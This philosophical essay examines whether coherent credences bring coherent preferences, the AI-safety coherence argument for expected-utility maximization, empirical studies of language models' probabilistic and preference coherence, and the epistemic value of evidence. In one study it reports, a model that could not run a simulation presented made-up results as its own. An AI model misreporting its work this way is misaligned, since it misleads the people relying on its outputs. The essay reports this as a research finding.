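An account based on truth gives the number a meaning without connecting it to choices, but that meaning depends on how the engineers trained the program. If they trained it to minimize the cube of its error, which isn't a strictly proper score, it should print about 0.67 on days when its data support 0.8, and it would be a mistake to treat 0.67 as its credence. A strictly proper rule is therefore also useful here because it lets us read credences directly from the output of a well-trained predictor.

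The same reasoning suggests that even a pre-trained language model might have credences about what comes next in a text, though not about the subjects of its sentences. Its training usually penalizes it by −ln x, where x is the probability it gave to the actual next token. Since its probabilities for the possible tokens must add up to 1, it can minimize its expected penalty only by matching them to how often each token comes next. Suppose 70 per cent of the writers who answer the question "Do we use only a tenth of our brains?" say yes. The ideal predictor gives "yes" a probability of 0.7, even if the rest of its training text makes it obvious that the claim is false. That is exactly the right credence about the next token, though it would be far too high as a credence about brains.

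Hofweber and colleagues deny that truth is the standard for a pre-trained model's states, because the model only has to fit its data. This is convincing for claims about brains but less convincing for claims about the text, since it is either true or false that the next token is "yes". A defender of their view could answer that the model doesn't represent the text as something to have opinions about. Whether it does depends on its internal states, and Hofweber and colleagues set that question aside by granting that language models represent the world. But a model whose probabilities for the next token always add up to 1 can't violate probabilism about which token comes next, so any incoherent credences it has must be about other things.

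Treating credence as a primitive concept doesn't settle the question either. It means we don't have to define credence in terms of preferences, but it doesn't give us a test for whether something has credences. Eriksson and Hájek say that the concept belongs to our best theory of rational belief and decision. Only the part of that theory about belief applies to a predictor, so someone would need to argue that this part can apply without the part about decision.

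Some philosophers would say that none of these accounts matters unless the program is conscious. Strawson, in *Mental Reality*, holds that only a being with experience can have mental properties, and he assumed that the machines of his time had no experience. He describes a machine with a round hole and a square hole that sorts circles from squares. People can do this too, but he is reluctant to call it a mental ability in the machine. If credences are mental, a weather program without experience has none, whether or not it has preferences. Strawson admits that he is describing an intuition rather than giving an argument. The dominance theorem would still apply to the program's numbers, whether or not they are credences, but on his view the program would be a badly designed instrument, like the bathroom scale, rather than an irrational reasoner.

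## Does having coherent credences bring coherent preferences with it?

A reasoner's credences could satisfy every norm we have discussed while its preferences were incoherent. Most people who predict that advanced AI systems will have coherent preferences rely on arguments that resemble the Dutch book and accuracy arguments, but the arguments about preferences need their own assumptions.

### Four reasoners

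Suppose a forecaster, Bea, has credences that satisfy the probability axioms and match every chance she knows, and that she updates them by conditionalization. For her holiday, she prefers Athens to Bergen, Bergen to Cadiz, and Cadiz to Athens. No utility function fits these preferences, because Athens would need a higher number than Bergen, Bergen a higher one than Cadiz, and Cadiz a higher one than Athens.

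Her cyclic preferences about where to go do not affect her accuracy, because her Brier score for rain in Bergen depends only on her credence and on whether it rains there. The table compares her with three other people.

| | Coherent preferences | Incoherent preferences |
|---|---|---|
| **Coherent credences** | Ana: 0.4 in rain and 0.6 in no rain; prefers a concert ticket to a book and a book to nothing | Bea: 0.4 and 0.6; prefers Athens to Bergen, Bergen to Cadiz, and Cadiz to Athens |
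| **Incoherent credences** | Carl: 0.6 and 0.6; shares Ana's tastes and weights the two possibilities equally when he chooses | Dan: 0.6 and 0.6; has the same cycle as Bea |

Carl is possible even though people are supposed to weight outcomes by their credences, because he first divides each credence by their sum, 1.2, which gives each possibility a weight of 0.5. He values a concert ticket at 10, so a gamble that gives him the ticket only if it stays dry is worth 5 to him. His preferences among gambles on the weather are exactly those of an expected utility maximizer with credences of 0.5 and 0.5.

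If credences just are the weights people use in choosing, then Carl's real credences are 0.5 and 0.5. One could raise a similar doubt about Bea, because Savage's theorem derives credences only from preferences without cycles. But her cycle concerns only holidays. If her bets for small sums are orderly, the betting formula still gives her credences of 0.4 and 0.6.

### Cycles, gaps and indifference

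A person whose preferences form a cycle has no utility function. Neither does a person with a gap, a pair of options where they neither prefer one nor are indifferent. Gaps violate the condition we called totality, which is usually called completeness in this debate.

Someone with a gap between two options prefers neither, just like someone who is indifferent. But a slight improvement to one option always creates a preference if the person is indifferent, and may not if they have a gap. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will prefer whichever pot gets an extra dollar. Now suppose a woman has no preference between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album. Adding a dollar to the egg probably won't make her prefer it to the album. If it doesn't, she has a gap. If she were indifferent, she would value the album exactly as much as the egg alone, and so would prefer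 the egg with the dollar to both.

Someone who is indifferent between all things, like the Zen monk, has a utility function. We can give every outcome the value 0, and then each of his choices maximizes expected utility. His preferences are complete, transitive and coherent. A reasoner with no comparative attitudes neither prefers any outcome to another nor is indifferent between them, so it has no utility function. The dollar test can't distinguish the two, because it requires an improvement that the subject prefers, and neither of them has any preferences for one thing over another.

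People can also rank every option without cycles and still have preferences that don't maximize the expectation of any utility function. A man who would refuse any chance of death, however small, for any amount of money violates continuity. The doctor who weighted bad outcomes by more than their probability violates independence.

### Does everyone without a utility function lose something?

Bea looks easy to exploit. If she has a ticket to Cadiz, she will pay £1 to swap it for Bergen, £1 to swap Bergen for Athens, and £1 to swap Athens for Cadiz. She ends up with her original ticket and £3 less. Philosophers call a series of trades like this a money pump.

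Her good credences don't remove the cycle, but they can protect her from this pump if she knows which trades are coming. She can predict that once she has the ticket to Athens, she will swap it for Cadiz. Accepting the second trade would therefore lead to Cadiz, and she prefers Bergen, so she stops after one trade, having paid £1. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson has devised more elaborate pumps for agents who foresee every trade.

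Writers on AI safety have built a general argument on cases like this. They call a strategy dominated if an available alternative is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none.

1. There are theorems showing that any agent who can't be represented as maximizing expected utility is liable to pursue dominated strategies.
2. Sufficiently advanced artificial agents will not pursue dominated strategies.
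3. So we will be able to represent such agents as maximizing expected utility.

In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley (posting as EJT) denies the first premise. He goes through the theorems people cite and finds that none supports it.

| Theorem | Result | Why it doesn't support the premise |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann and Morgenstern | An agent maximizes expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms | It doesn't concern dominated strategies |
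| Savage | A similar result that also derives the agent's probabilities | The same |
| Dutch book | A bettor is open to a sure loss if and only if her credences violate the axioms, or she updates by another rule | It constrains credences, not preferences |
| Cox | Degrees of belief that satisfy certain axioms have the structure of probabilities | It concerns only beliefs |
| Complete class | A policy is undominated if and only if it maximizes expected utility for some probabilities that are all above zero | It assumes complete and transitive preferences |

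The third row matters most here because it means Bea's credences could pass every Dutch book test and we could still infer nothing from them about her holidays.

Money pumps might still supply the missing argument, but they require assumptions about how agents choose. Suppose the woman has the egg and a dollar. She can swap both for the album, and then swap the album for the egg alone. She has a gap between the options at each step, so she might make both swaps and lose a dollar for nothing, but her preferences don't require her to. Thornley suggests a policy of never choosing anything she likes less than an option she has already turned down. Under this policy, she won't swap the album for the egg alone, because she has already turned down the egg with the dollar.

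He also proves that this policy never makes her act against her preferences if her strict preferences are transitive and she can foresee the trades and her own choices. Suppose she turned down A and now faces B and C, and the policy rules out B because B is worse than A. The policy would conflict with her preferences only if C were worse than B. But then C would also be worse than A. She would have foreseen that both B and C were worse than A, and would not have turned A down.

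John Wentworth suggested that agents with gaps in their preferences should trade only for something they strictly prefer. This rule protects the woman from losing her dollar, but it fails if she starts with only the egg and can swap it for the album, then swap the album for the egg and a dollar. She refuses the first swap because she doesn't strictly prefer the album to the egg, so she misses a free dollar.

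Gustafsson has a stronger money pump, which assumes that only what can still happen affects whether a choice is rational. If he is right, the woman who now has the album may reasonably swap it for the plain egg, whatever she turned down before. The mistake must then be her first swap, and he uses this to construct a case in which an agent with gaps in her preferences can't avoid a loss. Thornley replies that a prediction about AI needs a different premise, that advanced systems will in fact ignore the options they have rejected. If remembering those options is easy and prevents losses, we have little reason to believe this premise. His reply weakens the prediction but doesn't refute Gustafsson's claim about rationality. It also affects Gustafsson's money pumps against cycles and other violations, because they assume that preferences are complete.

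### The replies

Many of Thornley's readers objected to his title. One compared it to saying that there are no impossibility theorems about voting because their assumptions can fail. The complaint is fair. Coherence theorems do exist if the term covers any theorem about coherent agents, but the argument's first premise is still false, so the argument still fails.

Charlie Steiner raised the more substantial objection that an agent following the policy looks from the outside as if it had complete preferences, because it behaves as though it equally valued whatever options it happened to choose between first. Another reader added that decision theory deals only with behaviour, so how the agent represents its preferences internally doesn't matter.

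Thornley answers with an agent that pays to swap vanilla ice cream for strawberry, strawberry for chocolate, and chocolate for vanilla. The agent is wasting money if it cares about flavours, but it may be getting what it wants if it cares about sequences of trades. We can't predict whether it will keep making these trades until we know what its preferences are about, and once we know that, we can detect gaps from its behaviour. Steiner is right that some utility function will fit the choices the woman has made so far, but which one fits depends on the order in which the offers arrived, so it doesn't help us predict her choices.

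Another reader objected that the policy requires an agent to remember what it has turned down, when it might get better results by using that memory for something else. The same reader doubted that the policy would work among hostile agents, since an agent can't always refuse what a hostile one wants to do to it. These are good reasons to expect some pressure towards simpler preferences. But they depend on the agent's memory and circumstances, so they don't restore the claim that every agent with gaps is liable to a loss.

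### Utilities over whole histories

Rohin Shah had already challenged the argument from the opposite direction. His *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* argues that any behaviour maximizes some utility function, if the function can range over complete histories of the world. For example, we can give the value 1 to every history in which Bea does what she actually does, and 0 to all others. She then maximizes expected utility even while she pays £3 to get her own ticket back. A utility function built the same way would make a robot that only twitches an expected utility maximizer too.

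If utilities can be assigned to entire histories, the conclusion that advanced agents maximize expected utility is trivially true and doesn't imply that they pursue goals. To make it informative, we have to limit what utilities can depend on, for example to holiday destinations and money. Bea is then incoherent, but that limit reflects our assumptions about what she cares about.

Katja Grace replied in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. She allows that the situations in which an incoherent agent loses out may never arise. But where they could, the agent does worse by its own standards than it could have, so it has a reason to change. After losing £3, Bea would settle on a ranking of the three cities and pursue it more consistently, rather than decide that she had always wanted to go round in circles.

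This is persuasive for an agent that already wants things and keeps losing them. It has less force for the woman with the egg and the album, who can avoid the loss by adopting a policy and leave her gaps as they are. It has no force for a reasoner without preferences, because nothing would count as a loss to that reasoner, so the pressure Grace describes could not give it a first goal, though it can strengthen goals an agent already has.

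### Two kinds of dominance

A strategy can be dominated only for an agent who cares about the outcomes. Ending up £3 poorer is worse for Bea only because she cares about money. Accuracy dominance, by contrast, requires only that we judge credences by their accuracy, whatever the reasoner wants.

So neither kind of dominance implies the other. Bea may pay money and get nothing for it, but her credences are not accuracy-dominated. A monk with credences of 0.6 in snow and 0.6 in no snow has accuracy-dominated credences, but he can't pursue a dominated strategy, because no outcome is worse than another in any respect he cares about.

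The accuracy argument also needs a completeness assumption, because it requires weighing errors about different propositions against each other. But gaps in that weighting matter less than gaps in preference, because some coherent credences dominate the monk's on every weighting, whereas an agent with gaps in its preferences may have no loss to correct.

### Do language models have coherent credences?

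We can look for both kinds of coherence in a single language model by asking it how likely something is and which of two things it prefers. Its answers may not express credences, and Hofweber and colleagues' conditions may not always hold, but we can still check whether the numbers it gives satisfy the probability axioms.

Researchers usually put each question to the model in a separate conversation, so that it can't copy its earlier answers. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that the axioms still apply across conversations, because the questions concern the same possible worlds in each one. If the answers don't fit a single probability function, either the model's beliefs violate the axioms or its answers misreport those beliefs.

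Whether a model answers related questions in one chat or in separate chats has a large effect on how coherent its probabilities are. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) used questions about future events to build ten scenarios for each of three rules. The rules were that the probabilities of exhaustive alternatives should add up to 1, that an event should be at least as likely as anything that implies it, and that two descriptions of one event should get the same probability. In separate chats, answers broke the rules more than half the time for almost every combination of model and rule. Within a single chat, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke them in 10 per cent of scenarios, and Gemma-4-31B in one scenario out of 30. The models can evidently apply the rules when their earlier answers are in view, but this ability falls short of having one stable set of credences.

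*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) reports a harder test of seven recent models. It uses the law of total probability, under which P(X) is the sum of P(z) × P(X given z) over every possible case z. In one item, several news sources disagree about whether a textile plant will close, and one of them may be careful or careless. The correct probability that it is careful is 0.258. The plant's chance of closing is 0.114 if the source is careful and 0.374 if it is careless, so the overall chance is 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307. A model gets a separate question for each of these probabilities, and the test compares its direct answer about the plant with the value its other answers imply.

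Potash measures the difference in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). For probabilities near 0.5, a difference of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points. The figures in the second column are estimates of how much inconsistency remains after allowing for random variation when the wording changes.

| Model | Average difference | Persistent part |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
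| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 |

The persistent part can exceed the average because it is calculated from squared differences, which gives more weight to a few large ones, and from a smaller set of items. The estimates are rough, and only those for GPT-6.1 Sol, DeepSeek, Gemini and Haiku are clearly above zero. GLM and Gemini have the same average, but GLM's answers mostly vary around consistent values, while Gemini's are off in the same way each time. Averaging several answers would therefore help with GLM but not with Gemini.

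In every model, items with larger inconsistencies also had larger errors, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. The dominance theorem doesn't imply this, since it guarantees only that some other set of credences is more accurate than an incoherent set whatever the truth is, not that greater incoherence means greater error. Part of the correlation is automatic, because two conflicting answers to one question can't both be right.

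Some systems output probabilities directly instead of writing them in a reply. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) tests whether one such system, Jev, gives a statement and its negation probabilities that add up to 1. Jev's measured violation is 0.064, compared with 0.293 and 0.122 for two ways of extracting probabilities from the language model Qwen3.8-27B. Jev still isn't coherent, and its probabilities for three exclusive and exhaustive alternatives add up to 0.14 more than 1.

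### Do they update by Bayes' rule?

*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) proposes testing updates with the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient. This is the correlation between how far a model's log-odds move when evidence arrives and how far Bayes' theorem requires them to move, given the model's own probabilities for the evidence. A high correlation is a weaker requirement than conditionalization. The doctor who plans to move from 0.5 to 0.7 or 0.3, when she should move to 0.8 or 0.2, always moves her log-odds by about 61 per cent of the right amount, so her correlation is a perfect 1.

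Filbry and colleagues compared models' probabilities with the exact answer. They invented families of fictional proteins and gave each model the prior probabilities and the likelihood of each experimental result for each kind of protein. The model then chose experiments, received the results and reported its new probabilities. When models had to answer without reasoning first, their probabilities were badly wrong after only a few experiments. On average, their final probability for the true protein was at least 30 percentage points lower than that of a Bayesian program that chose its own experiments.

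Reasoning removed most of the error. Newer open models came close to the exact probabilities, and Gemma-4-31B did as well as the Bayesian program throughout. In a harder version with no exact formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose simulation as its method, but it had no way to run one and reported made-up results. When the researchers let it run code, it wrote a working simulation and matched the Bayesian program.

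These experiments show that a model can calculate what conditionalization requires when someone supplies the prior and the likelihoods. Filbry and colleagues tested whether models also update their own opinions this way. They had models play Twenty Questions about animals and checked the models' probabilities against the models' own judgments of how likely each answer was for each animal. With reasoning, Gemma-4-31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

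### Do their preferences fit a utility function?

The best-known evidence for coherent preferences comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of these outcomes, presenting each pair in both orders.

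Since the answers varied, they fitted a model in which each outcome has an average utility μ and a variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is then

Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the normal distribution. If the two averages differ by 1 and the variances add up to 1, the model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time.

The fit was better in larger models. In the largest, less than 1 per cent of sampled triples contained a cycle, whereas choosing by coin toss would produce cycles in a quarter of them. Larger models also came closer to valuing a lottery at the expected utility of its prizes. When they answered open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models picked the option with the highest fitted utility over 60 per cent of the time.

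*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the fitting procedure on seven newer models, and the fitted utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices that the researchers had held back. So the result doesn't depend on one team or one generation of models.

But the format can't detect gaps in preferences, because the models had to reply with "A" or "B". Mazeika and colleagues treated decisive answers as a sign of completeness, but the woman with the egg and the album would also have to name one, and might name the same one every time out of habit. According to *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), the method also treats any remaining inconsistency as random variation, even if it is systematic.

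### What happens when an option improves

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, used a test much like adding a dollar to the egg. They took 100 of the original outcomes and wrote three weaker and three stronger versions of each, making seven-step ladders. They then paired each version with 30 unrelated statements, 20 times each. A model with coherent preferences should never choose a better version less often than a worse one over the same statement.

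On average across 16 model configurations, only 59.5 per cent of the seven-step series passed. When the models directly compared two versions from the same series, they picked the better one 97.3 per cent of the time. The failures appeared when they compared those versions with outside alternatives.

These figures are compatible with the earlier results because a series has six steps and fails if any of them goes the wrong way. If each step had an independent 8 per cent chance of a reversal, about 61 per cent of series would pass. A utility function could therefore predict more than nine choices in ten even though about four series in ten contained a reversal. Whether we call such a model coherent depends on whether we require it to satisfy the axioms exactly or only approximately.

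A model could also pass the test by never choosing a ladder statement, because its win rate would be zero at every step. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the best score, 80.1 per cent, but its win rates hardly rose along the ladders. Only 58.0 per cent of its series showed a statistically reliable trend, compared with an average of 77.2 per cent. Some of its success may come from ignoring the improvements, as someone with wide gaps would.

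In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) gave six models a description of a traveller or a tenant and asked how much that person would pay for various flights, flats and hotel rooms. They also asked how much the price of one offer would have to change to make it as attractive as another. Suppose the person would pay up to $500 for a room priced at $300, and up to $400 for another priced at $250. The first room is worth $200 more to them than it costs and the second $150 more, so the second would need to be $50 cheaper to be as attractive.

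Depending on the model, the two methods gave reliably different answers in 41.7 to 87.5 per cent of comparisons and favoured opposite offers in 2.1 to 12.5 per cent. For all six models, the researchers rejected the hypothesis that a single set of dollar values lay behind the answers in every group of questions. The misfit was 1.6 to 6.1 per cent of typical prices for flights and flats, but 18.9 to 44.9 per cent for hotels. This doesn't show that the models' own preferences are incoherent, because they were judging somebody else's preferences and may just have described them badly.

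### Do both kinds of coherence rise with capability?

The evidence suggests that the coherence of a model's credences is connected with its capability, but not in a simple way. The two most coherent models in Potash's test, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, are strong general models, and the least coherent, Claude Haiku 5.5, is a small, fast one. But the top two used only about 400 to 500 tokens of reasoning per answer, while DeepSeek, which came third, used about 16,900. A model's answers also did not become more coherent when a change of wording led it to reason for longer about the same question.

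The studies disagree about whether preferences become more coherent as models get larger. Mazeika and colleagues found that they do. Ajayi and colleagues found no steady rise within the GPT-5.4 family, where the middle-sized model did best, and found that switching reasoning on had a larger effect than model size. The figures are the percentages of ladder series that passed.

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
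|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1 | 74.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3 | 58.6 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9 | 74.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0 | 80.1 |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5 | 70.7 |

Developers often train small models on the outputs of larger ones, so size is a poor guide to capability here. Reasoning didn't help every model, since GLM-4.5 got worse with it. In the GPT-5.4 family, a smaller share of series had a reliable upward trend when reasoning was on, so flatter win rates may explain part of the improvement.

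None of these studies measured both kinds of coherence in the same models. Even if the two rose together, that wouldn't show that coherent credences produce coherent preferences, because a model that gets better at keeping its answers consistent would improve on both tests. A better experiment would train a model only to give coherent probabilities, then check whether its preferences had become more coherent too.

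## Can a reasoner choose what to investigate and compute without preferences?

A language model in a coherence test answers the questions researchers give it, but a reasoner working alone has to decide which questions to ask, which evidence to collect and how long to think about it. The accuracy norms discussed so far don't cover these decisions, because they compare credences in a fixed set of propositions, given fixed evidence. The goal of accuracy can guide some of the decisions, but something else has to settle what it leaves open.

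### Evidence that costs nothing

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers the expected utility of a decision. Pérez Carballo (2018) illustrates Good's method in *Good Questions* with two coins. The first is fair and the second has a 0.7 chance of landing heads. If a woman correctly predicts how both will land, she wins nothing for two heads, $5 for heads then tails, $10 for tails then heads, and $15 for two tails. Her best prediction is tails then heads, with expected winnings of 0.35 × $10 = $3.50. If an oracle first tells her how the fair coin landed, her expected winnings rise to $4.25. If it tells her about the biased coin instead, they rise to $5.75, so she should ask about the biased coin.

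Now suppose she wants only accurate credences. She expects a quadratic score of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for her credence about the fair coin and 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for her credence about the biased one. The oracle's answer about either coin would reduce that coin's score to 0 and leave the other unchanged, so she should ask about the fair coin. Which question she should ask therefore depends on whether she wants accuracy or money, even when both answers are free.

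Wayne Myrvold and Pérez Carballo developed an accuracy version of Good's theorem. It concerns someone with coherent credences who will learn which member of a partition is true and then conditionalize.

1. Take any result that would change her credences. On a strictly proper measure, someone with the new credences expects them to be less inaccurate than the old ones.
2. She can average these comparisons now, weighting each result by her present credence in it. The average for the old credences is simply the inaccuracy she expects from them today.
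3. So she expects to become less inaccurate by learning the result, unless she is certain that it won't change her credences.

For the quadratic score, the expected improvement in a credence is the average squared distance it will move. The doctor's credence in infection will move by 0.3 whatever the test result, so her expected score falls by 0.3² = 0.09, from 0.25 to 0.16.

Myrvold (2010), in *Epistemic Values and the Value of Learning*, gets a similar result from a stability requirement on epistemic value. He defends this requirement by appealing to coherence over time, and does not assume that accuracy is the only epistemic value. The theorem also implies that if one experiment would answer everything another answers and more, the more informative one is better. For example, a laboratory that reports the exact level of an antibody is more useful to the doctor than one that reports only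 "positive" or "negative".

The theorem concerns what she can expect, so the doctor's test may still mislead her. Someone who gives bad outcomes extra weight may decline the test for that reason. On the risk-weighted rule we applied to her updating plans, conditionalizing on the test has a value of 0.256, slightly worse than the 0.25 she gets by not looking. The quadratic score isn't well suited to such a person, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Catrin Campbell-Moore and Bernhard Salow have shown that risk-sensitive people are sometimes required, on purely epistemic grounds, to decline free evidence.

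### Ranking the questions

An ordinary expected-accuracy maximizer should take free evidence whichever strictly proper measure she uses. But she often has to choose between pieces of evidence, and then the best choice can depend on the measure.

In another of Pérez Carballo's examples, someone will toss a coin three times. The coin is either fair or has an 80 per cent chance of landing tails on each toss. A man can find out either whether the coin is biased or how the first toss will land. The table shows the expected improvement from each answer, depending on his credence that the coin is biased.

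| Credence in bias | Brier: bias | Brier: first toss | Logarithmic: bias | Logarithmic: first toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.040 | 0.105 | 0.325 | 0.691 |
| 0.3 | 0.092 | 0.086 | 0.611 | 0.677 |
| 0.5 | 0.110 | 0.086 | 0.693 | 0.647 |
| 0.7 | 0.092 | 0.097 | 0.611 | 0.602 |
| 0.9 | 0.040 | 0.124 | 0.325 | 0.539 |

At 0.3, the Brier score favours asking about the bias and the logarithmic score favours asking about the toss. At 0.7, the reverse is true. Pérez Carballo tried 45 combinations of possible biases and prior credences, and found that the two scores agreed in all but 10.

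Strictly proper measures of accuracy can disagree about which evidence to gather, even when only one proposition matters. Suppose the doctor can replace her usual test with a scan that has a 0.3 chance of settling for certain whether the patient is infected, and otherwise shows nothing. On the quadratic rule, the scan's expected score is 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.175 and the test's is 0.16, so the test is better, since lower scores are better on both rules. On the logarithmic rule, the scan's expected score is 0.485 and the test's is 0.500, so the scan is better. Every strictly proper measure endorses a coherent reasoner's present credences, but these measures can rank sources of evidence differently, so someone has to choose a measure before she can use expected accuracy to choose her evidence.

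Two questions can also score equally on accuracy when one seems better to investigate. Suppose a coin has landed heads four times in five tosses, and a woman has a credence of about 0.7 that it is biased towards heads. She has the same credence that the mint made it five days ago, and treats the two propositions as independent. On the Brier score, she can expect learning the answer to either question to improve her credences by the same amount. Pérez Carballo thinks the question about bias is nevertheless better on epistemic grounds, because a bias would help explain the four heads.

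He proposes giving more weight to accuracy about propositions that would contribute more to an explanation. (His formula does the opposite, because it halves the penalty for errors about the bias. Doubling the penalty would do what he intends.) He recognises that the weights depend on what needs explaining. If the woman also wants to know why the coin is so shiny, its age becomes relevant. He therefore defines the measure relative to an explanatory goal, and accuracy doesn't determine which goal she should have.

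### The price of a test

Gathering evidence usually takes money or time. Suppose the doctor can order several tests of the same kind, that their errors are independent, and that she must decide in advance how many to order. Each further test lowers her expected score by less than the one before. To compare this reduction with the cost of the test, she has to put a price on accuracy. The last two columns show what each test is worth to her if she would pay £1,000, or £500, to lower her expected score by one point.

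| Number of tests | Expected score | Improvement from the last test | Worth at £1,000 a point | Worth at £500 a point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.160 | 0.090 | £90 | £45 |
| 2 | 0.118 | 0.042 | £42 | £21 |
| 3 | 0.085 | 0.033 | £33 | £16 |
| 4 | 0.064 | 0.021 | £21 | £10 |

If a test costs £30, she should order three at the higher price for accuracy and one at the lower. Without such a price, she has no reason to stop, since a fifth test would lower her expected score again. The accuracy arguments can't provide the price. Multiplying every score by 1,000 wouldn't affect the theorems about probabilism and conditionalization, but it would change how many tests she should buy at a given price.

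The value she places on accuracy could come from the treatment decisions her credence will guide, which would make it a matter of practical utility. If she wants the truth for its own sake, that value still reflects how much she wants it compared with other things. Likewise, according to the encyclopedia, epistemic utilities measure an investigation's epistemic worth, which a person must then weigh against practical and perhaps moral considerations.

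Philosophers disagree about whether inquiry has a built-in aim, and what that aim would be. In *Inquiry beyond knowledge*, Beddor (2024) argues that inquiry aims to maximize the epistemic value of our credences. He prefers this to the more common view that it aims at knowledge, because he thinks people can know an answer without being absolutely certain of it. David Thorstad denies that inquiry has any such built-in aim. According to Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction*, he argues that epistemic norms for belief seem to come from an aim like accuracy, and that inquiry has no such aim, so no epistemic norms apply to it. The doctor's tests don't settle this dispute, because Beddor can say that people needn't pursue an aim regardless of what they must give up. But on either view, the doctor can't decide when to stop testing by considering accuracy alone.

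### Which propositions deserve a credence?

Even if we ignore the resources that inquiry uses, accuracy alone is an absurd guide to what to have opinions about. Someone with credences of 0.5 in X and 0.5 in not-X has a total Brier score of 0.5, where lower is better. She can halve that score in every world by ceasing to have any opinion about not-X. If we average the scores instead of adding them, dropping not-X makes no difference, but she can bring her average to a perfect 0 by giving up both opinions and keeping only a credence of 1 in a tautology.

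This threatens the accuracy argument for probabilism. Under Undominated Dominance, the man's credences of 0.6 and 0.6 are irrational only because an alternative dominates them and nothing dominates that alternative. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 are such an alternative if we compare them only with other credences in the same two propositions. If we allow smaller agendas, something dominates 0.5 and 0.5 too.

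The obvious remedy is to refuse to compare credences on different agendas, but Carr argues in *Epistemic Expansions* that we can't always do this. It seems irrational to change a credence when the evidence hasn't changed, and abandoning a credence is a way of changing it. So at least sometimes, keeping an opinion must be better than losing it. She then considers how a measure might reflect this.

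- Adding up penalties makes every uncertain opinion a burden, so the best agenda contains only tautologies, contradictions and other known necessities.
- Averaging penalties makes an opinion a burden if it is worse than the average. Carr describes someone with a credence of 0.8 in one truth who could form a credence of 0.6 in another. If we include the negations, her average quadratic penalty would rise from 0.04 to 0.10, even though the new credence is on the right side. Someone who already has both credences expects an average of 0.20, and expects to lower it to 0.16 by giving up the less confident one.
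- Adding up rewards, for example 1 minus the quadratic penalty, makes every new opinion an improvement unless it is certain and false. A person could then improve her beliefs by inventing new distinctions, and even certainty in both a proposition and its negation would be better than no opinion about either.

Carr leaves the third option open. An ideal reasoner has unlimited room for opinions, and contradictory credences would still be worse than coherent ones about the same propositions. But she sets aside limits on memory and attention, so her defence can't help a reasoner who has to leave some questions out.

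She also considers treating a missing opinion as neither good nor bad, like a credence of 0.5, and thinks something like this may be right. On the quadratic rule, a credence would then be worth 0.25 minus its penalty. Someone with a credence of 0.9 expects it to be worth 0.25 − 0.09 = 0.16, and someone with a credence of 0.51 expects it to be worth 0.0001. So 1,601 credences of 0.51 would have a higher total expected value than one credence of 0.9.

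Derek Parfit found the same pattern in population ethics, the study of how to compare populations of different sizes. If we rank populations by total well-being, a large enough population of people whose lives are barely worth living is better than a smaller population of very happy people. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion. If we rank them by average well-being instead, adding happy people makes a population worse when they are less happy than the average. Carr noticed the analogy, and Pettigrew proved an impossibility theorem like those in population ethics. Such theorems show that no method of comparison can satisfy all of a list of conditions that each seem reasonable.

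Talbot (2019), in *Repugnant Accuracy*, uses the problem against accuracy-first epistemology. He argues that the only plausible way to avoid the repugnant conclusion is to say that accuracy about some propositions has no value, or almost none. He then proves that that claim is incompatible with the standard accuracy arguments for probabilism.

Suppose a woman gives no weight to errors about whether the number of blades of grass on her lawn is odd or even. Credences of 0.9 in "odd" and 0.9 in "even" then receive zero penalty, as do 0.5 and 0.5, so nothing dominates them. Talbot concludes that accuracy-first epistemology can't show that everyone should have coherent credences about everything. He means this to cover values close to zero as well, although a small positive weight would restore the dominance theorem for a fixed agenda.

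Defenders of probabilism can respond with a weaker claim, that the opinions a reasoner already has about a set of propositions are defective if other opinions about the same propositions are certain to be more accurate. Which propositions to consider is then a separate question, which a person may settle by curiosity or usefulness. Defenders who respond this way also give up the hope of deriving every epistemic norm from accuracy.

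### Truths of logic that nobody has worked out

A limited reasoner has to choose what to calculate as well as what to observe. Suppose a woman has narrowed the centre square of a sudoku to 4 or 7. Let T be the proposition that if the rules and the printed digits are as they appear, the centre square is a 7. If working through the puzzle would prove T, then T is a tautology, because one can write out the whole puzzle using "not", "and" and "or".

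Her credences are 0.5 in T and 0.5 in not-T, which seems sensible when she is halfway through the puzzle. But T is true in every logically consistent world, so her Brier score is 0.5 in all of them, while credences of 1 in T and 0 in not-T would score 0. The dominance argument therefore implies that she is irrational for not having finished the puzzle. It also implies that everyone should be certain of every tautology on their agenda, including those that would take centuries to prove.

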